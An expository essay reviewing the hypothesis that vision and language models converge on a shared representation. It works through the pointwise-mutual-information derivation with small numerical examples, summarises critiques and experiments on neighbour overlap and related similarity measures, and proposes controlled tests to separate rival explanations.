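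When Shi and colleagues trained real image classifiers on 250,000 small pictures, all 96 pairs agreed on neighbours even without weight decay, which they had not predicted. These pairs shared a design, an objective and a source of images, so the result is weak evidence that a vision model and a language model would agree. The pressures would lead those two to one representation only if the same representation is best for both.

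### From co-occurrence to one table of similarities

To show how different models could converge, Huh and colleagues describe an idealised world made up of a sequence of separate events. We see only observations of these events, such as photographs or phrases. Each event has exactly one photograph and one phrase, and no two events share either.

The model in this world is a *contrastive learner*. It receives pairs of observations and has to tell real pairs, which occurred close together in time, from random pairs. Let P(a) be the probability of observation *a*, P(a, b) the probability that a real pair consists of *a* and *b*, and *p* the share of real pairs in training. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a given pair is real are

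odds = p × P(a, b) / [(1 − p) × P(a) × P(b)]

and taking logarithms gives

log odds = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))] + log [p / (1 − p)]

The first term is the *pointwise mutual information* (PMI) of *a* and *b*. It is 0 if they occur together as often as they would if they were independent, positive if they do so more often, and negative if less often. The second term is the same for every pair. The learner has to express its estimate of the log odds as the inner product of two embeddings, so with enough data and successful training

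⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = PMI(a, b) + constant

An invented world with three events illustrates this. The first three columns of numbers give the probability of each real pair, and the last three give its PMI, using natural logarithms.

| | sea | boat | desk | PMI with sea | PMI with boat | PMI with desk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sea | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.29 | −1.79 |
| boat | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.58 | −1.79 |
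| desk | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.36 | −1.79 | −1.79 | 0.81 |

Sea and boat each make up 0.30 of all observations. If they were independent, they would form 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09 of the pairs in each order. They actually form 0.12, so their PMI is log(0.12/0.09), or 0.29. Sea and desk would form 0.12 by chance but form only 0.02, so their PMI is −1.79.

The squared distance between two embeddings is the sum of each one's inner product with itself, minus twice their inner product with each other. The constant cancels, so the squared distance from sea to boat is 0.58 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.29 = 0.58, and from sea to desk it is 0.58 + 0.81 + 2 × 1.79 = 4.97.

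The calculation is the same whether the observations are photographs or phrases. If each event has one photograph and one phrase, photographs occur together exactly as often as the events do, and so do phrases. A vision learner and a language learner then arrive at the same table and the same distances without seeing each other's data. Huh and colleagues call the result a representation of reality in the sense that its similarities record how often the underlying events occur together, however a model observes them.

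### The colour study

To illustrate this with real data, Huh and colleagues asked whether colours that occur together in pictures are also close together in language. They sampled 300,000 pairs of pixels no more than four pixels apart from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They computed the PMI of every pair of colours, then placed the colours in three dimensions so that the distances between them matched the PMI values as closely as possible.

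For language, they took 20 colour words from a study in which 51 people named the colours on a chart. They put each word into three short sentences, such as one saying that "this" is that colour, and averaged the embeddings. They did this with two language models, one trained by a contrastive method and the other trained to fill in missing words. For each model, they turned the distances between words into a three-dimensional layout as before. They then rotated, shifted, scaled and, where necessary, mirrored each layout to match CIELAB, a colour space designed so that equal steps look about equally large to people.

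All three layouts roughly resemble the perceptual one, including the layout from a language model that was not contrastive. This supports the idea that co-occurrence in two very different kinds of data can contain the same structure. But Huh and colleagues present the match as pictures, and they adjusted each layout to fit before comparing them. The vision layout also comes from counting pixels rather than from a trained vision model.

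Colour is also a favourable case because it has few dimensions and ordinary language has many words for it. The language models learned from text written by people who see colours, so any resemblance between the models' layout of colours and human perception may come from human perception itself. Finding the same match for the shapes of leaves or the layout of rooms would be harder and more informative.

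### When observations lose information

Photographs and captions do not correspond one to one. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their result holds strictly only if every modality preserves all the information about the events. To see what happens otherwise, suppose the language in the three-event world has one word, "seaside", for both sea and boat. Summing the entries in the table shows that seaside forms a pair with itself with probability 0.56 and with desk with probability 0.04 in each order. In the text model, the squared distance between sea and boat is now 0, because they are the same word, while the squared distance from either to desk is 4.84, close to the original 4.97. The text model still separates desk from the other two events but can no longer distinguish sea from boat.

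Real captions omit details in much this way, so the idealised theory can predict mostly coarse agreement once we allow for lost information. Coarse agreement is therefore compatible with both models learning from the statistics of the same world, but it contradicts the claim that they arrive at the same representation of it.

Huh and colleagues propose a weaker version for such cases. The model with less information should agree with the other up to a cap, which depends on how much information the two inputs share and on the capacity of each model. This is reasonable, but they give no way to calculate how much overlap a given amount of shared information should produce, so a supporter can attribute any plateau to the cap after seeing it. Comparing two sets of human captions, as suggested earlier, would give an independent estimate.

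Equal information does not guarantee agreement either. As Koepke and colleagues point out, we could write out the pixel values of a photograph as text. The text would contain everything in the picture but lack the structure that makes language useful. In the idealised world, this text is as good an observation as any other, but a language model trained on ordinary prose would probably extract little information from it.

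Even when observations are one-to-one, the theorem requires each event to appear equally often in both modalities and in the same combinations with other events. Bangachev and colleagues object that the PMI table may differ between modalities and training sets. For example, people photograph birthday cakes more often than tax returns, but they probably don't write about the two in the same proportion.

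### When models do not fit the theorem

Bangachev and colleagues also doubt that real models can reproduce a PMI table. Such a table may cover billions of items, while the embeddings they consider have at most 4,096 coordinates. Embeddings of that length can match the table only if a few thousand directions account for most of its variation, and Bangachev and colleagues know of no evidence that this is the case.

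A table of inner products must also satisfy certain constraints. For example, no item or weighted sum of items can have a negative inner product with itself. The three-event table meets these constraints only if the added constant is at least about 0.6. Huh and colleagues prove that a suitable constant exists if co-occurrence is smooth enough, a condition they call "somewhat strict". They add that models may converge without matching the table exactly, which is true, but then the proof no longer establishes how close they come.

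A larger problem is that the derivation applies to contrastive learners, whereas the language models in the main experiment learned to predict the next token. Huh and colleagues cite work suggesting that predictive models also learn co-occurrence relations, but Bangachev and colleagues consider it unclear whether PMI is relevant to language models and general image models. The derivation doesn't fit some contrastive models either. CLIP and SigLIP adjust a scale factor called the temperature during training, which changes which embeddings are best.

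### The order of criteria by strength

In the idealised world, two models agree on every distance. Neighbour overlap tests for a much weaker form of agreement, and Shi and colleagues make the difference precise by ordering criteria for agreement. One criterion is stronger than another if every pair of models that meets the first also meets the second. The table lists the main criteria from strongest to weakest, with the differences between models that each allows.

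| What the two models must share | What may still differ | Measure that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Every distance | Nothing | None of those used here |
| Every distance, up to a common scale | The unit of distance | CKA |
| The order of all distances | Any increasing function applied to all distances | RSA |
| Each item's ranking of the others | A different increasing function for each item | None of those used here |
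| Each item's *k* nearest neighbours | The order within the list and outside it | Neighbour overlap |

Spanning trees belong on a separate branch. The order of all distances determines them, but neighbour lists don't, and they don't determine neighbour lists.

Exact agreement on one row implies exact agreement on every row below it, but not on any row above it. The theorem therefore predicts high neighbour overlap, but so does every theory on which models agree about neighbours for some other reason. A low score is more decisive, because models whose neighbour lists differ cannot agree exactly on any row. The lists of the vision and language models measured so far do differ, so these models have not reached the endpoint that Huh and colleagues describe.

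Their hypothesis is about the direction in which models are moving, and a rise in the bottom row of the table doesn't show how far up the table models' agreement will eventually reach. Models could approach full agreement on distances, or they could come to agree only on neighbours, as the Aristotelian hypothesis suggests. The table's order also holds strictly only for exact agreement. When agreement is partial, two models can have a high CKA but a low overlap.

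### Two objectives, one world and two geometries

A theorem by Shi and colleagues shows that the distances may depend on the objective even when the data are identical. They compare two contrastive learners. One uses InfoNCE, which has to pick the true partner of an item from among several random ones, and its inner products approach the PMI. The other uses the *spectral contrastive loss*, which can be written as

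−2 × (average inner product of real pairs) + (average squared inner product of random pairs)

For a pair (a, b), this is lowest when the inner product equals P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)), the ratio inside the logarithm of the PMI. Both learners therefore represent the same fact about the world, one as the ratio itself and the other as its logarithm.

In the three-event world, the ratios are 1.78 for sea or boat with itself, 1.33 for sea with boat, 0.17 for sea with desk and 2.25 for desk with itself. The spectral learner's squared distances are therefore 0.89 from sea to boat and 3.69 from sea to desk. The logarithmic learner's are 0.58 and 4.97. Boat is the nearest neighbour of sea for both learners, but the squared distance from sea to desk is about four times that from sea to boat for the spectral learner and more than eight times for the logarithmic learner.

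Shi and colleagues prove the general result for a finite artificial world in which the chance of two items forming a real pair grows exponentially with a fixed similarity. They also normalise the embeddings to length one. If D is a squared distance in the InfoNCE learner and *t* is the temperature, the spectral learner's squared distance approaches

2 × (1 − exp(−D / 2t))

This function always increases with D, so distances have the same order for both learners, and the two agree exactly on neighbours. But the function flattens at large distances, so their geometries never match, however much data they receive.

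Simulations in the artificial world matched the theorem. The researchers compared 96 pairs of learners on the order of all distances among eight items. When trained on about 270 million examples, no pair agreed exactly, but with about 17 billion, 94 pairs did. The mismatch in distances settled at the predicted value, which was above zero. Agreement took so many examples because requiring the exact order is a strict test.

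The Aristotelian hypothesis predicts this pattern of shared order and different distances. The pattern also weakens the idea of a single representation of reality, because the world determined only the order, while the training objective determined the geometry. But on 500,000 small images, all 64 pairs of networks trained with the two objectives failed the test of agreement even on neighbours. After the distances were given a common scale and starting point, the best increasing function removed a median of only 15% of the remaining mismatch. The theorem shows that a common world can produce agreement on neighbours without agreement on distances, but it does not yet explain the agreement found in real models.

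### Other reasons why models might agree

#### Overlapping data and subject matter

Koepke and colleagues suggest that broad agreement on categories comes from overlapping internet data, but they do not test this. A model trained only on images and one trained only on text share no training examples, though their data can cover the same subjects. The same websites supply both the photographs and the prose, and people choose what to photograph and describe. Two models could then agree because both learned from the subjects people chose to record.

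The available evidence is consistent with this explanation but doesn't rule out others. Bangachev and colleagues compared all 435 pairs of 30 representations and used regression to relate agreement to model properties. Agreement was higher when the model with less training data had seen more text or more images, and when both models were recent. The researchers attribute this to noise, since a model that has seen more examples makes smaller errors. However, bigger and newer training datasets probably also have more in common, and many of the model properties rise together.

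They also measured how well language models and text-embedding models agree on single English words, comparing 500 words at a time from common to rare. Agreement fell as words became rarer, roughly in line with one over the square root of a word's frequency, which is also the rate at which statistical errors shrink as samples grow. The trend persisted among words that are a single token and within single parts of speech, so it doesn't merely reflect how models split rare words into tokens. This is good evidence that exposure to a word affects agreement, but it doesn't show whether the models would agree equally well if each had learned the word from unrelated texts.

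#### People as the link between pictures and text

The captions come from people or models that have seen the pictures. A caption such as "a dog on a beach" reflects a choice of which objects to mention and what to call them. The language model is given that caption, so its agreement with a vision model may show that the vision model separates the things people tend to name. The small text models that Balestriero and LeCun trained on descriptions of pictures had high overlap, which fits this explanation.

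The way people categorise what they see could explain why image and language models agree on captioned images. This explanation only partly competes with convergence on reality, since people name dogs and beaches partly because they differ in ways that matter. But because captions depend on human vision, the images and text are not independent sources of evidence about the world.

#### Shared broad categories

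Any two systems that have to separate animals from vehicles will agree on that division, however they represent the details. In the earlier example of 16 topics, this kind of agreement was enough to produce an overlap as high as the original 0.16. It can't explain all the agreement between models, because some remained among 15 million items, though missed duplicates may explain part of what remained.

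#### Common designs and research habits

Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the research community may produce some of the convergence. Researchers often aim for systems that reason and perform like people, and they favour designs that run well on the available hardware. Both habits could make models similar even if other good representations exist.

Comparisons between image and text models have used almost only transformers for both, which leaves this possibility open. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, a ResNet-based world model showed low overlap, which suggests that design matters, but this evidence comes from only one network of a different type.

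### Different readings of partial agreement

Koepke and colleagues replace Plato's single reality with the *Umwelt*, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term for the world as one kind of animal perceives it. A tick perceives differences in temperature and a bat perceives echoes, so their worlds may overlap only slightly. On this view, vision and language models share broad categories but organise the details differently. A similarity score measures how well we can translate between two models' representations, and a higher score need not mean that they are converging on a single representation.

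The view that models learn partly overlapping worlds fits the present measurements well, especially the high agreement between models of one modality on details that divide pictures from text. But it predicts less about the future than the hypothesis it opposes. It is compatible with almost any score below 1, so it needs a prediction about where agreement will stop. It also partly depends on the claim that the remaining gap comes from how the models organise information and not from missing information. That claim is uncertain because averaging the tokens of long captions may still hide information that the models have.

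*Reality and Practice* accepts the evidence of convergence and the mathematics but rejects the philosophical conclusion. It argues that a table of similarities contains only relations between items, that the idealised argument ends in a statistic of the data, and that neither requires an ideal object behind the data. Drawing on Wittgenstein's later philosophy, it treats categories as useful compressions whose members have overlapping resemblances but no single feature common to all. It holds that pictures and words go together because people use them together in a physical world, and that the geometry on which models converge reflects this changing practice at one point in time.

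The criticism is right about the mathematics. In the derivation, an "event" can be any label that links a photograph to a phrase, as Huh and colleagues say in a footnote. They also suggest that the joint distribution of such labels could itself be the Platonic reality, so the two positions are closer than their names suggest. They still differ on how far human practice shapes the representation that models converge on. If its influence is strong, models trained on the records of different societies should converge on different geometries.

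Bangachev and colleagues propose a model in which networks share information about which attributes each item has. To look for this structure, they trained *sparse autoencoders*, which rewrite an embedding as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, in this case 32 to 128 features out of 16,384. On captioned COCO photographs, neighbour overlap between two models was usually higher for their sparse features than for their original embeddings, especially when the models were of different modalities.

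We would expect this rise in overlap if the models share attributes and the rest is specific to each model. We might also expect it from any procedure that removes variation specific to one model. The compression that Herbst and colleagues tested sometimes raised the overlap slightly too, without any assumption about attributes. Bangachev and colleagues note that sparse autoencoders do not always find the same features, and that one feature may mix several meanings.

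*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues, 2026) stresses that similarity scores cannot show whether two models share the same attributes. It treats translating an embedding from one model into the other and matching the two models' features one to one as separate abilities. In the paper's experiments, training for either ability did not reliably produce the other. Accurate translation between a vision model and a language model would therefore not show that both divide the world into the same parts.

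If two models had the same geometry, we should be able to match their items from the geometry alone. Huh and colleagues suggest that the convergence proposed in their Platonic hypothesis could help connect modalities without paired data. In tests by Dhimoila and colleagues, methods that used no pairs failed to find the right matches between real embeddings, but pairing as little as 1% of the data was enough. Koepke and colleagues cite a study by Schnaus and colleagues that did match images and text without pairs, though only on collections with 100 categories. The failures without pairs could be due to the methods, but the improvement from so few pairs is what we would expect if models share a coarse layout that leaves many detailed matchings possible.

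All these readings concern how models arrange items, and none shows that models compute in the same way. Two networks can place a wolf next to a dog through different computations, just as two programs can produce the same sorted list with different algorithms.

### Observations that would separate the explanations

Existing models differ in data, objective and design all at once, so comparing more of them on more captioned pictures would do little to distinguish between these explanations. Controlled training could distinguish between them. The table lists some experiments and the results that would favour each explanation.

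| Experiment | Result that favours convergence on a common world | Result that favours a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Train vision and language models on sources from different places that cover the same kinds of things | Overlap stays about the same | Overlap falls, which points to shared sources |
| Test on texts by people who know the objects but have not seen the photographs | Models still agree on details within a category | Only agreement on categories remains, which points to the captions |
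| Train a transformer and a very different design on identical data | They agree about as well as two transformers | They agree much less, which points to shared designs |
| Train language models on text from distant periods or cultures | Agreement on physical things rises with ability | Each model stays close to its own society's usage |

The second experiment is probably the easiest to run, since it needs new text but no new models. The text could come from a museum catalogue, if curators described the objects from their records and someone else took the photographs. The entries would need enough detail for the test to be fair, because short entries could lower the overlap for the same reason that short captions do.

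Models trained on data from sensors that people lack, such as radar or sonar, would test the philosophical readings, because nobody selected those signals for how they look. If such a model agreed with a vision model on the details of the same scenes, and agreed more as both improved, human description could not explain the agreement. A lasting gap would fit the idea that the models have separate perceptual worlds, provided the two sensors recorded enough of the same information.

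Koepke and colleagues propose a direct test of how much of a picture's content text can preserve. One model describes a picture in words, and another reconstructs the picture from the description alone. If descriptions of under a thousand words allowed faithful reconstruction, missing information would be a poor explanation for the gap between vision and language models. If they did not, the next step would be to identify the content that survives and measure agreement on it separately.

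The co-occurrence argument needs its own test. Researchers could count how often objects appear together in video and in text, compute a PMI table for each, and compare the tables with each other and with the distances in trained models. If the tables differed, the two kinds of data would not share the statistic that the argument assumes. If the tables matched each other but not the distances in the models, the account of what the models learn would be wrong.
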